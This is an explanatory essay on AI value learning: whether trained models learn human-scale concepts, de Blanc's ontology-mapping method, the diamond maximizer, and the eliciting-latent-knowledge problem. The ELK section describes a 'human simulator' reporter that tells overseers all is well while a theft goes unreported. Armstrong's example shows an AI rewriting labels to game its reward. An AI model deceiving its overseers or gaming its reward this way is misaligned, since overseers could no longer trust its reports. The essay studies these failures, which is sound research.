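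Even then, the learner acquires a concept of when people would use a word, which can differ from the concept that should guide its actions. Steiner doubted that people can reliably tell an AI what they value through text, even when it prompts them. People contradict themselves on questions they have hardly thought about. For example, people are confused about whether a copy of someone's mind running on a computer would be healthy, and a good predictor of text will reproduce their confusion.

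### Whether concepts can come before values

Some researchers have hoped to avoid the problem of values by teaching an AI only concepts. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is the problem of getting an AI to report truthfully what it knows. If an AI could answer factual questions about a plan, people could apply their own values to the answers and decide whether to carry it out.

In *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, Robert Miles argues that training an AI on questions that don't involve values can't teach it to apply human concepts to sufficiently strange plans. Such questions, like whether a diamond is on its pedestal, may teach the AI our present concepts. But people change their concepts when they meet a sufficiently new situation, and how they change them depends on what they care about. Because the training data exclude values by design, even a perfect grasp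 of today's concepts wouldn't let the AI predict how people would extend them.

The history of the concept of death fits this argument. For most of history, people's hearts, breathing and brains stopped at nearly the same time, so nobody needed to decide which of them defined death. Then ventilators made it possible to keep a heart beating in a patient whose brain would never work again. In 1968 a committee at Harvard proposed treating such patients as dead. Its two reasons, the burden on families and hospitals and the difficulty of obtaining organs for transplants, were both about what people valued. A machine trained on every death certificate up to 1950 could not have learned from them whether to count these patients as dead. Some religious communities still reject the committee's proposal.

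Other concepts seem to extend without much help from values. People first judged temperature by touch and later with thermometers, and physicists now apply the concept to the insides of stars. They preferred accurate, simple theories, which is a value of a sort, but a machine can apply that preference without knowing anything else about what people want. Miles's argument is strongest for concepts that group things by what they mean to people, such as health, death or dancing, and these are unfortunately the concepts a value learner needs most.

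Even for these, the AI may not need to know all of a person's values. In the same talk, Kim describes an experiment with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Her team defined a concept as "a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task" and extracted concepts from AlphaZero that were missing from human games. Some of the world's best players tried a set of positions, saw what AlphaZero would have played, and then tried new positions that used the same concepts. They improved, some considerably, although there were some concepts that none of them learned. In one position, AlphaZero gave up its queen for less valuable pieces with no immediate gain, to dominate the board much later. The players could see why this was clever because they also wanted to win. Extending the concept of a good sacrifice requires knowing the aim of chess, but not the players' other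 values.

Everyday concepts usually serve several purposes, which can conflict in new situations. Doctors, relatives, priests and people waiting for a kidney all use the concept of death, but for different purposes. To apply a concept in such situations, one would need to know at least how people weigh its purposes, which is less than all of human values but more than an ELK dataset is meant to contain.

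Such a dataset may contain more than its designers intended. When people say which objects are strawberries, they also reveal something about what they do with strawberries. In the experiments by Wynn and colleagues, the similarity ratings helped with nearly all of the ten sets of values, but the programs still needed people's ratings of 25 actions before they could use the similarities.

The AI could also ask people about new cases and let them extend their own concepts. Steiner's commenter recommended this kind of active learning, and it is probably the best answer to Miles when the cases are few and people can understand them. It gets harder when a plan raises thousands of questions or the situation takes years to understand, because the AI then has to predict what people would decide.

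Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and machines have to align their concepts before anyone can try to align values. If Miles is also right, a machine needs concepts to learn values and needs values to extend those concepts. The two claims are compatible if the machine learns concepts and values together, as the joint method did with Alice's preferences and her picture of the neighbourhood. When Ana says she would count herself healthy with a steady-flow pump because she could dance again, she tells the machine both what she means by "healthy" and what she wants her health for.

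## What scale today's trained models represent

A person can teach a machine what they mean by "healthy" only if its world model contains something the word could refer to. In theory, a learner rewarded for prediction gradually shifts towards modelling the world in terms of physics. Researchers can now check whether this happens in trained models, at least in small worlds where they know the correct physics.

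These checks are easy to overinterpret, because a model can contain a concept without using it much. Suppose an assistant predicts what Ana does on Fridays. If someone can tell from the assistant's internal activity whether Ana is dancing, the assistant contains that information. But it might predict her movements from her phone signal, in which case erasing the information about dancing would leave every prediction unchanged. An assistant that uses the concept to predict might still choose which evenings to book by copying last month's calendar. So there are three separate claims: that a model contains a human-scale concept, that it uses the concept to predict, and that its choices depend on the concept. All three must be true for a value learner. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* draws part of this distinction, between the concepts an AI has and those it uses in a particular piece of reasoning.

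### Orbits without gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and could predict their positions almost perfectly. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a neural network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law.

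Researchers simulated ten million solar systems and recorded the positions of the star and planets at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position in each sequence. On solar systems it had never seen, the model's predictions accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in position.

The researchers tested what the network had learned with an *inductive bias probe*. They trained it a little further (*fine-tuning*) on a small set of newly labelled inputs, then looked at how it labelled other inputs. With so few examples, the network has to guess the other labels, and its guesses show which inputs it treats as alike. The researchers repeated this with many sets of labels. A network that relies on the true state of the world should give two inputs the same label whenever they lead to the same state, and should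 often give them different labels when the states differ.

For an orbit, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The network often gave similar labels to orbits in very different states and different labels to orbits in nearly the same state. The researchers also fine-tuned it to output the strength of gravity, which Newton's law makes proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²,

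where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. They then searched for the formula that best summarised its answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which ignores distance altogether. A comparison program that received the true state produced the correct law every time.

The clearest clue to what the network had learned instead comes from the board game Othello. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves, without showing them a board, until the move they ranked first was legal about 90% of the time or more. When they fine-tuned networks to output the board, the predicted boards were often wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. In the probe, too, networks were more likely to give two different boards the same label if the same moves were legal on both.

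The probe's scores are consistent with this. After training to predict moves, the transformer scored 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect, while an untrained copy scored 0.84. Training lowered this score in all five network designs that the researchers tested.

Grouping boards by their legal moves is a coarse-graining that suits the training task. Similarly, a model trained only to predict which bus Ana catches could treat a night out and a night shift as one state, because she takes the 8:30 bus to both. That description would be coarser than the human scale and would leave out why she is going. So although an unlimited learner may tend towards modelling physics, these limited networks seem to have learned whatever distinctions their next prediction required.

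A different training target might preserve more detail. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) proposes training a transformer to predict its own next internal state, so that it learns a *belief state*, a summary of the past that is as useful as the full history for predicting everything that follows. Two Othello boards with the same legal moves now usually allow different moves later, so a belief state would have to distinguish them.

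### Changing the training or the test

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so at the start of training the network represented two neighbouring bins as no more alike than two at opposite ends of the solar system. Even after training, its internal representation only roughly preserved the bins' order, and a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. A network that can't recover distances reliably is unlikely to find a law that depends on them.

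Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead. They added noise to the past positions during training, which made the network better at recovering from its own errors. They varied how many past positions the network received as input, and tested how well a weighted sum of its internal activity could reproduce the gravitational force or the shape of the ellipse. The table gives R², the share of the variation in each quantity that the weighted sum captures.

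| Past positions visible | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | More accurate |

Over a short time step, Newton's law determines a planet's next position from its current position and the one before. A network given only those two positions has to compute something like the force. Given a hundred positions, it can fit an ellipse and predict the next position along it, which is also less sensitive to noise. A designer who rewarded prediction alone would therefore get a network that fits Kepler's ellipses.

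A tighter limit pushed this network towards the underlying law. In the Game of Life, by contrast, a shortage of computing power would lead a learner to gliders and away from the rule. So a designer can't assume that restricting a learner will move it to a higher level of description. However, this experiment was simpler than the original by Vafa and colleagues, which also varied the masses. Here the star's mass never changed, so the force depended only on the planet's position.

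Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) questioned this test in *The Observer Effect in World Models* because fine-tuning changes the network being tested. They left the network unchanged and looked for a weighted sum of its internal activity that gave the force at the next step. On 50 sets of orbits unlike those in training, this sum had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After fine-tuning in the style of Vafa and colleagues, the correlation was 0.05. A weighted sum of the raw inputs reached only 0.45, so the network's own processing accounted for some of the higher correlation. The fine-tuning data contained only one value for the star's mass, and fine-tuning on them weakened the network's representation of speed and distance.

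Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested several networks trained to predict simulated supernova explosions, all of which predicted them poorly. Their own method found almost no sign of the correct energy in these networks, but fine-tuning produced a correlation of 0.71, apparently because the network learned the energy during the test itself.

The two groups disagree less than they seem to. A weighted sum can show that the network contains information about the force, but not that the network relies on it, because, as Vafa and colleagues point out, many different descriptions of the world may be recoverable from the same activity. Their own probe comes closer to testing reliance because it measures how the network extends what it has learned to a new task, but it may damage the knowledge it is meant to detect. On the evidence so far, the orbit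 network contains a fair approximation of Newton's force, but nobody has shown that the network uses it.

Another way to get more physics into a network is to train it on physical quantities directly. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the coordinate bins and the task of predicting the next position, but also trained the network to output each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant in an orbit. The average squared error of its forecasts fell from 1.08 to 0.14, although the 1.08 figure varied enormously between training runs. In a separate test, they combined positions measured relative to the star with an objective about how the representation of each body changes over time. After the network was fine-tuned on a few force labels, the agreement between predicted and true force directions was 0.54, where 1 is perfect. This was better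 than the plain network's 0.34 but still far from matching Newton's law.

Christou and colleagues also built a system that contained physics its visual predictor didn't use. It learned from images of swinging pendulums, and one version had an extra component trained to learn the equations of motion. The visual predictor made exactly the same forecasts with or without this component. The predicted swing improved only when the equations generated each new state, which cut the average error in the pendulum's angle from 0.88 to 0.22 radians. Similarly, a value learner with a separate component that modeled Ana's wants could make predictions and plans without using it.

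### Predicting pixels or something more abstract

Planets don't want anything, and a network can describe their orbits without everyday concepts, so videos of ordinary scenes are a better place to look for human-scale objects. Videos also allow a comparison between two training objectives. Some networks learn to fill in the missing pixels of a video, while joint-embedding predictive architectures fill in a learned representation of the missing part, which lets them discard unpredictable details.

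Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, compared V-JEPA, a network of the second kind from Meta, with the pixel predictor VideoMAEv2, using a test borrowed from research on infants. Each pair of videos shows almost the same scene, but in one something impossible happens, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out. The researchers measured the error in the network's predictions of what followed and counted its answer as correct if the error was larger for the impossible video. Guessing would be right half the time.

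V-JEPA scored 98% on a set of videos called IntPhys, and 66% and 62% on two other sets. VideoMAEv2 did only slightly better than untrained networks, as did two language models that can process video when asked which video was impossible. Even a version of V-JEPA trained on just 128 hours of video beat chance on IntPhys. On a private set of IntPhys videos, the main version did at least as well as human volunteers on every property tested.

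These results are encouraging for value learning. Objects that continue to exist when hidden and fall when nothing supports them belong to the human scale, and V-JEPA apparently learned something about them without labels. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective, because the networks also learned from different data. V-JEPA's knowledge was also uneven. A smaller version scored 98% on whether objects need support but showed no significant gain over untrained networks on collisions.

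Later results have weakened the case further. In *IntPhys 2* (2025), which uses more complex scenes, both kinds of network scored close to chance, including V-JEPA's successor, V-JEPA 2. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) tested one size of V-JEPA 2 on the original three tests, and it scored 97% on IntPhys but only 53% and 57% on the others.

A low score could mean that a network lacks the information or that its prediction error doesn't reflect it. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested these possibilities separately. They first trained a simple classifier to tell possible from impossible events using V-JEPA 2's internal activity. The classifier was right 58% of the time, compared with 49% for a pixel-trained network. The same kind of classifier identified which of four visual styles a video had with 98% accuracy, so appearance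 was far easier to recover from V-JEPA 2's activity than physical possibility was.

The advantage over pixel prediction also depends on the classifier. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports 78% for V-JEPA 2 and 76% for the original VideoMAE, another pixel predictor, when using a more powerful classifier that could track changes over time. The pixel-trained network may hold the information in a form that a simple classifier can't extract, or the stronger classifier may have learned part of the task itself, as apparently happened during fine-tuning with the supernovas.

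Hristov and colleagues then looked at the prediction error, using a sphere that falls towards either a solid platform, where it should stop, or a gap, which it should fall through. V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the sphere stopped, even when there was a platform to stop it. The error depended on how the sphere moved, not on whether the movement was possible. A single cut-off for "impossible" flagged every video in which the sphere correctly stopped on the platform. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) identifies a related weakness in such tests, which is that an error added up over a whole scene can't show whether the impossible event caused it.

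V-JEPA 2 contains some information about physical possibility, but its prediction error is a poor guide to whether an event is physically possible. If the model detected that Ana's evening had gone wrong, this might only be because she had stopped moving.

The training objective is only one influence on the level at which a model describes the world. Hristov and colleagues changed the colours in videos and measured how far the representation moved, compared with the typical distance between unrelated videos. In V-JEPA 2, the shift was 57% of that distance in the first layer and 8% in the last. The effect of colour changes also shrank with depth in the pixel-trained network, although its training rewarded getting the colours right. For intuitive physics, the middle layers may be best. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) found that V-JEPA 2's middle layers did better than its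 final ones, and suggests that the final layers serve the training objective and may lose information about objects. A single network can therefore describe the world at several levels, and a designer who wants the human-scale description has to find the layers that contain it.

### Whether different models converge

If all capable networks ended up with much the same concepts, it would matter less how they were trained. The *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed in 2024, predicts something like this. It holds that networks trained for different tasks, on data as different as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of the reality behind the data. It is closely related to the natural abstraction hypothesis and to the idea that similar features and circuits form in many different networks. For example, vision networks of several designs all develop detectors for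 edges and curves.

But a more modest explanation is that the networks learned from the same kind of data. People photograph things that interest them, usually from about head height and at a distance that shows a whole person or dog. They write about the same things. Two networks trained on this material may agree because both have learned how people see the world.

This explanation is partly good news for value learning, because it gives us a reason to expect human-scale concepts in today's networks. We should expect them most in language models, which learn from text full of people's concepts. Liu and colleagues mention earlier research that recovered a map of the world from a language model's internal representations. But if shared data explain the agreement, it might not hold for a network that learned mainly from genome sequencers, particle detectors and the logs of other machines.

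Edge detectors are close to the mathematically best way to encode a small patch of an image. A good learner would find them whether or not it represented dogs or dancing as people do, so they don't settle whether trained models share human concepts. Researchers are also more likely to notice tidy, familiar-looking features than odd mixtures, which tend to differ from one network to the next. One vision network, for example, had a unit that responded to cat faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars.

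A defender can reply that the problem is narrow data, and that a network trained on everything, including satellite images, medical scans and protein structures, would converge on the true structure of the world. People would still have chosen what those instruments record and at what resolution, but this objection seems fairly weak if the range of instruments is wide enough. A deeper objection is that physical theories use different concepts at different scales, and the passage from one theory to another isn't always smooth. Even describing a gas by its temperature means choosing which molecular arrangements to group together. A network trained on data from every scale might therefore learn a patchwork of descriptions, with no single description underlying them all.

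A patchwork of models would be enough for Steiner's purposes, as long as one of them was human-scale. If networks converged on a single model of everything, a designer would still have to find the human scale within it. Agreement between networks also doesn't show, by itself, what scale they represent. Two networks that sorted every video by colour would have perfect representational alignment with each other and very little with a person.

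The orbit experiments test convergence on a small scale, without photographs or text. Liu and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same kind of orbits, and the number of visible positions decided whether it represented mainly ellipses or mainly forces. Each version still contained a rough form of the other description, with an R² of about 0.9. That could count as partial convergence, though the two descriptions of Ana's health showed that a rough form may not be enough. In *JEPA-Anything* (2026), a network trained without physical labels to predict representations of simulated orbits recovered Kepler's relation between an orbit's size and its frequency almost exactly. This is further evidence that networks can find real regularities unaided, although this regularity, like the ellipses, was one of Kepler's.

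*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* suggests that whether an AI's concepts converge with human ones may depend on the kind of concept. Concepts for things we perceive, such as dogs and chairs, should stay close to human ones, because the features people use to recognise a dog may be the best ones available. Concepts in fundamental physics should become more alien as better theories replace them. An advanced AI would probably also invent concepts for its own tasks, as people invented the pawn for chess. Dancing plausibly belongs with the perceptual concepts. Health is harder to place, because people recognise it partly by how someone looks and acts and partly through theories of the body that keep changing.

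### From prediction to choice

The orbit and video networks described so far only make predictions, so they can't show whether a system's choices depend on human-scale concepts. Hristov and colleagues came closer with three models that predict what a scene will look like after a given action. The models' errors rose when the researchers supplied the wrong action, so the models did use that information. But their errors also rose when the researchers changed only the colours. If a planner chose actions by comparing such predictions with a picture of its goal, it could choose a plan that got the colours right and the objects wrong.

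The programs Wynn and colleagues tested made better choices with human-like similarities, but the researchers had supplied the similarities and built the programs to use them. An AI that has learned human concepts from its training data might still base its decisions on something else.

Testing this requires situations in which a concept is present without the things that usually accompany it, or the reverse. Ana might dance in a friend's kitchen after leaving her phone at home, or spend an evening at the club doing the accounts. If the assistant's advice changes with the dancing and not with the phone or the club, that is some evidence that its choices depend on the concept. A stronger test would be to alter only the assistant's internal representation of whether she is dancing and see whether its advice changes. If only its predictions changed, its choices would not depend on the concept.

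Models trained on data that people didn't write or select would help show how much of the human scale comes from the world and how much from us. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, but people invented chess, so its data still reflects human concepts. Models of molecules and materials would be a cleaner test of convergence. Strong agreement among them would suggest that the structure of the world leads models to certain descriptions, but only at the scale of molecules rather than at the human scale.

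Testing whether the world's structure itself favours the human scale would require data that record people without describing them, such as a city's electricity use, footfall and radio signals. Several networks could be trained to predict these signals without any text or photographs. If all of them developed separate representations for individual people and for activities like dancing, that would be much stronger evidence than we have today that the world's structure favours the human scale. If they represented only patterns in traffic and power demand, the human-scale concepts in today's models would probably owe more to the people who supplied the data.

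## Translating human-scale values into a more detailed model

Even if a model contains human-scale concepts, an AI may not use them to make its plans. If its best predictions come from a more detailed model, it has to restate what people want in that model's terms, and the restatement can be wrong even when the original description was correct.

### An agent that makes diamonds

The standard example is Arbital's *diamond maximizer*, an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This goal involves no human values, and diamond has a short chemical definition, so the designers don't have to explain anything as complicated as dancing.

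Suppose the designers know about atoms but not what is inside them. They let the agent consider only worlds made of classical atoms, where each atom is a basic object with a type number and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. Carbon is type 6. The utility function counts type-6 objects bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects, and it is defined for every world the agent can consider.

Then experiments reveal nuclei and quantum mechanics. The designers would like the agent to conclude that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along, but it has no such hypothesis available. The simplest remaining explanation is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe that contains the computer. Arbital doesn't predict what that would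 look like, but it need not involve making diamonds in our world.

Allowing quantum hypotheses doesn't solve the problem on its own. The utility function finds no type-6 objects in a quantum world, so it gives every outcome there the same value, c. If the agent thinks the probability of a world of basic atoms is q, the expected utility of an action a is

(1 − q) × c + q × E[diamonds | a, basic atoms].

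The first term is the same for every action, so only the second affects the choice. Even if q were one in a trillion, the agent would choose all its actions for their effects in worlds that almost certainly don't exist.

An assistant could fail Ana in the same way. If its goal refers to a basic object called Ana but its new model contains only cells, every evening in that model gets the same score. The assistant then plans for unlikely worlds in which people are basic objects.

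A goal about the camera's output would still apply after any change to the agent's model of physics, because the output stays the same. But the agent could achieve that goal by holding a picture of a diamond in front of the camera.

One critic argued that the whole difficulty comes from the toy example, which leads people to write down a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it. An AI that had learned what a diamond is from evidence could repeat the learning process after the discovery of quantum mechanics. This is a good argument against defining goals by hand, but the learning process still has to find diamonds in the new model, and somebody has to specify how.

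### Mapping one model's states to another's

Peter de Blanc proposed an explicit procedure in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems*. He considers two models, each with a finite number of hidden states. At every step the agent takes an action x, the world moves probabilistically to a new state, and the agent observes a signal produced by that state. In the old model, T₀ˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states after action x, and A₀ gives the probabilities of each signal. T₁ˣ and A₁ are the corresponding probabilities in the new model.

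The utility function U covers only the old model's states. De Blanc therefore looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The map can be uncertain, so it might match a new state to one old state with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. The utility of a new state s is then an average over the old states z:

U′(s) = Σ φ(z | s) U(z).

To find φ, he also uses a map in the other direction, which he writes as φ⁻¹ even though it may not be an exact inverse. With a good pair of maps, either model can stand in for the other. For example, one could predict the result of an action in the new model by translating the present state into the old model, taking the action there and translating the result back. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should expect similar signals. De Blanc therefore chooses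 the maps that minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits one needs to record outcomes when using the second set of probabilities although the first is correct. It is added up over all starting states. (The printed formula has an extra map in each signal term, which doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices. The version above follows the paper's verbal description.)

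In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers there are five locations. He ran a simple search ten times from random starting points, and the best result matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one. The agent would still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. That result split the new middle location almost evenly between the two old middle locations (probabilities 0.503 and 0.496). De Blanc remarks that translating a state into the other model and back nearly restores it, but the new middle location returns to itself only 28% of the time.

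That ambiguity did no harm, because both of the old middle locations were worth nothing to the agent. A smaller case shows how it can matter. Suppose a machine chooses the music at Ana's club, and its old model says that she is either sitting or dancing. A fast song always gets her dancing and a slow song always makes her sit. In the new model there is a third state, in which she sways at the edge of the floor, and each song moves her only one step:

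| Ana's state | After a slow song | After a fast song |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting | Sitting | Swaying |
| Swaying | Sitting | Dancing |
| Dancing | Swaying | Dancing |

To keep the calculation short, suppose that the machine's camera is broken and shows the same blank picture in every state, so the signal terms are zero. The best φ matches sitting to sitting and dancing to dancing. It matches swaying to dancing with some probability p and to sitting otherwise. In the other direction, let x be the probability that φ⁻¹ turns the old "sitting" into swaying, and y the probability that it turns the old "dancing" into swaying. The quantity to minimise, in bits, is then

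−2 log₂(1 − x) − log₂ x − 2 log₂(1 − y) − log₂ y − log₂(x + (1 − x)p) − log₂(y + (1 − y)(1 − p)).

The lowest value is about 6.62 bits, at p = 0.5 with x and y both about 0.39. Counting swaying entirely as dancing or entirely as sitting gives 6.75 bits at best. The method therefore selects an even split, by a small margin of about 0.13 bits.

If dancing is worth 1 and sitting 0, swaying is worth 0.5. The machine would be indifferent between keeping Ana at the edge of the floor all night and tossing a coin to decide whether she dances or sits all night. Ana might think that swaying is nearly as good as dancing, or that swaying alone is worse than sitting with her friends. Watching her movements for longer wouldn't help, because the machine already has an exact model of how she responds to each song. De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, and what Ana thinks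 of swaying isn't part of that structure.

De Blanc called the method ad hoc and hoped that others would find better ones. It takes too much computation for large models, and it assumes that the agent's actions and signals stay the same. But it precisely defines one property we should want from a translation, that the two models agree about which states follow from which.

### Choosing a model to plan in

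A *value-learning sovereign* is an AI that learns what people value and then pursues it on its own initiative. Its designers could have it learn Ana's utility function in her ontology or in its own.

Most inverse reinforcement learning uses the AI's ontology, so it can mistake a gap in someone's knowledge for a preference, as it did with Alice and the bakery. Avoiding such errors already requires the AI to learn Ana's ontology, which is how she pictures the world.

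Learning Ana's utility function in her own ontology makes better psychological sense, but leaves open which model the AI should plan in. If it plans in hers, it can search through far more plans than she could and pick the one her model predicts will turn out best. This works well when a good plan is hard to find but easy to check, such as a timetable that suits twelve friends, but badly when her model is wrong. For example, if Ana doesn't know that grapefruit juice makes some heart medicines dangerously strong, an AI that plans in her model may serve her the juice with her heart tablets.

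The AI could plan in its native ontology instead. It would then need a map φ from histories in its own model, ω, to histories in hers, and could define

U_AI(ω) = E[ U_Ana(φ(ω)) ].

The planner would now avoid the grapefruit juice. However, it searches for histories with high scores, which include those that the map wrongly classifies as good. Suppose the map is wrong about only one plan in a million, which would be excellent for most purposes. A planner that compares ten million plans will find about ten of these errors, and it will choose one if it scores higher than every real solution. If the map treats any rhythmic movement to music as dancing, the winning plan might be to make Ana's legs twitch in time while she is unconscious. The map would therefore have to be far more reliable than one used only to describe events.

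A compromise is to plan in human-scale states but take the probabilities from the native model. The work on value equivalence showed that a planner that groups states into clusters needs only the correct probabilities of moving between clusters. But to calculate how likely Ana is to go from the bus to the dance floor, the AI has to identify both in the native model, which again requires a translation. The AI could restrict itself to predictions that need no translation, such as what a camera will show or what Ana will say, but it would then miss anything that doesn't affect the camera's images or her words.

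For ordinary tasks, the human-scale model seems safer, because its mistakes are mostly ones that people would make too. But people also want advanced AI to prevent those mistakes. Planning with the human-scale model wastes much of what the AI knows, unless people can first improve that model until it predicts as well as the AI's.

### Getting the detailed model to answer questions

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) treat translation as question answering. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its *predictor* works out what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor must have represented the theft in some form to predict the video correctly, but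 the video doesn't reveal the theft.

The designers therefore train a second component, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on its pedestal?" They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both answer perfectly in those cases.

The *direct translator* turns the predictor's variables into human ones. For example, if the predictor keeps a record of what is at every point in space, the reporter can check the points above the pedestal for a diamond. The *human simulator* uses only the predicted video and the actions, and answers with what a person who saw them would believe. Once the AI can fool people, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that all is well. If the training data contains human mistakes,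 the human simulator reproduces them and scores better than the direct translator.

Using better-informed people doesn't solve this problem, because the reporter could simulate them instead. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for a penalty that would make training favour the direct translator.

One idea is to penalise complexity, to favour a direct translator over a human simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people draw conclusions, whereas the translator only has to encode how the predictor represents a few concepts. If a model of human reasoning took, say, 100 million bits, even the imagined five-million-bit procedure for recognising dancing among particles would be shorter. But the penalty can fail when the predictor's model is larger or stranger. The translator may have to get longer with every layer between the predictor's variables and human concepts,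 until it is longer than the simulator, whose length stays the same because human reasoning hasn't changed.

The designers could also penalise a reporter for relying on results that the predictor works out late. The predicted video comes last, so a direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has established that the thief took the diamond, while a human simulator has to wait for the video. But a thief who will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out might first rig the camera so that it will always show the diamond. It is then certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, although he has not yet decided whether to take it. A reporter that says "yes" as soon as either the diamond is safe or people are sure to think so can answer earlier than an honest one, so the penalty favours the dishonest reporter.

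Christiano and colleagues thought penalising computation time was more promising, because a direct translator can reuse computation the predictor has already done. They found no training data that would guarantee the direct translator an advantage, but they couldn't rule out that such data exist.

The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, then offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* gives counterexamples to the main types of proposal. One proposal was to require that the reporter's answers change only slightly when the predictor's internal state changes slightly. A human simulator tends to fail this test, because its answer flips at the point where a trick becomes too fast for the camera to catch. But an honest reporter would also fail if the predictor stored its knowledge as sentences, because inserting the word "not" would change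 the predictor's state only slightly and reverse the correct answer.

These counterexamples show that a method could fail, but they give little evidence of how often it would. Christiano and colleagues sought a method that works however the predictor represents the world, and they acknowledged that ordinary training might be good enough. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that the worst case is solvable at perhaps 50%.

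They also doubted that the usual picture of higher and lower levels covers the most likely problems. They mentioned an AI that models the world at too high a level, predicting long-term events from principles about societies that never refer to individual people, like the bus company that counts passengers and has no record of Ana. But they worried most about messy mismatches, in which people wouldn't recognise the AI's concepts as concepts at all, and those concepts are neither finer nor coarser than ours. If they are right, finding the correct level of description would not be enough to produce a translation.

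### An AI that thinks in quantum fields

Wentworth expects many human concepts to have fairly short translations into an AI's ontology, but he has also described what would follow if they didn't. In the discussion of his *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he imagines an AI that models the whole world directly as quantum fields. Its model contains people, because it contains the fields that make them up, but none of its reasoning uses the concept of a person. To give it an instruction in its own terms, someone would have to specify it at the level of quantum fields.

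A reader objected that such an AI would surely be able to talk to people and pass their physics exams, so it must be able to use their concepts. Wentworth replied that it could do both without using those concepts. To talk, it could simulate what would happen after each sound it might make and choose the sounds with the best results. To pass an exam, it could simulate the person marking it.

This is the human simulator again, at a lower level. While Ana is present, the AI can predict whether she will approve of a plan without having any concept of approval. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that when she is absent, "what Ana would accept" no longer refers to anything the AI can predict and check. It refers to whatever the AI extrapolates from its training, which could be a pattern of air pressure that used to accompany her saying yes.

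The objector could still reply that the AI might simulate Ana and ask her. That would help if the AI's goal referred to the simulated Ana's answer, but the designers have no short way to specify that answer in a quantum ontology.

No real computer could simulate the world like this, as the earlier estimates of the computation needed for Ana's atoms alone show. The example is still useful because it separates the ability to talk about Ana's wishes from having goals in those terms, which we might otherwise confuse. An AI that talks fluently about her wishes can predict or produce the right words, but its goals may still be in other terms. Wentworth called the argument oversimplified and put the probability that natural abstraction generally fails at about 10–20%.

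Eliezer Yudkowsky, the researcher whose views the post tries to explain, expected a more uneven result. He thought an AI could well have a recognisable concept of electrons, because both it and people have to predict an environment that contains them. He expected larger differences in concepts that depend on the mind using them, such as "easy to understand", and he thinks human values depend strongly on human minds in this way. Others replied that representing what people want would still be an efficient way for an AI to predict them, if it needed to. If so, Ana's values would be somewhere in the model, and designers would have to find them and make the AI act on them.

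### When a concept comes apart

De Blanc's method produces a single map, even when several are reasonable. Stuart Armstrong wants the AI to notice these cases and offer alternatives. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he calls it *model splintering* when the features behind a goal stop occurring together, and *concept extrapolation* when the goal is carried over to the new situation.

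Armstrong gives the example of an AI that learns from pictures in which smiling people have the word "happy" written across them and everyone else has the word "sad". The AI gets a reward for the happy pictures and has no reason to distinguish the smile from the word. It then learns to change the writing, and can produce a frowning face labelled "happy". Armstrong's group has published a benchmark in which the AI must detect that the smile and the word no longer always appear together and suggest several things the reward might have meant, from which a person could then choose the smile.

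Every picture has a huge number of features, so the AI also needs to know which candidates are worth offering. New data can help it choose, even without labels. Armstrong illustrates this with pictures of two digits, one above the other. In training, both are zeros or both are ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit would also separate the two groups. If the AI later sees unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one, it learns that the top and bottom can differ, so it should offer those two features. If it instead sees pictures in which the left and right halves don't match, it should offer the halves.

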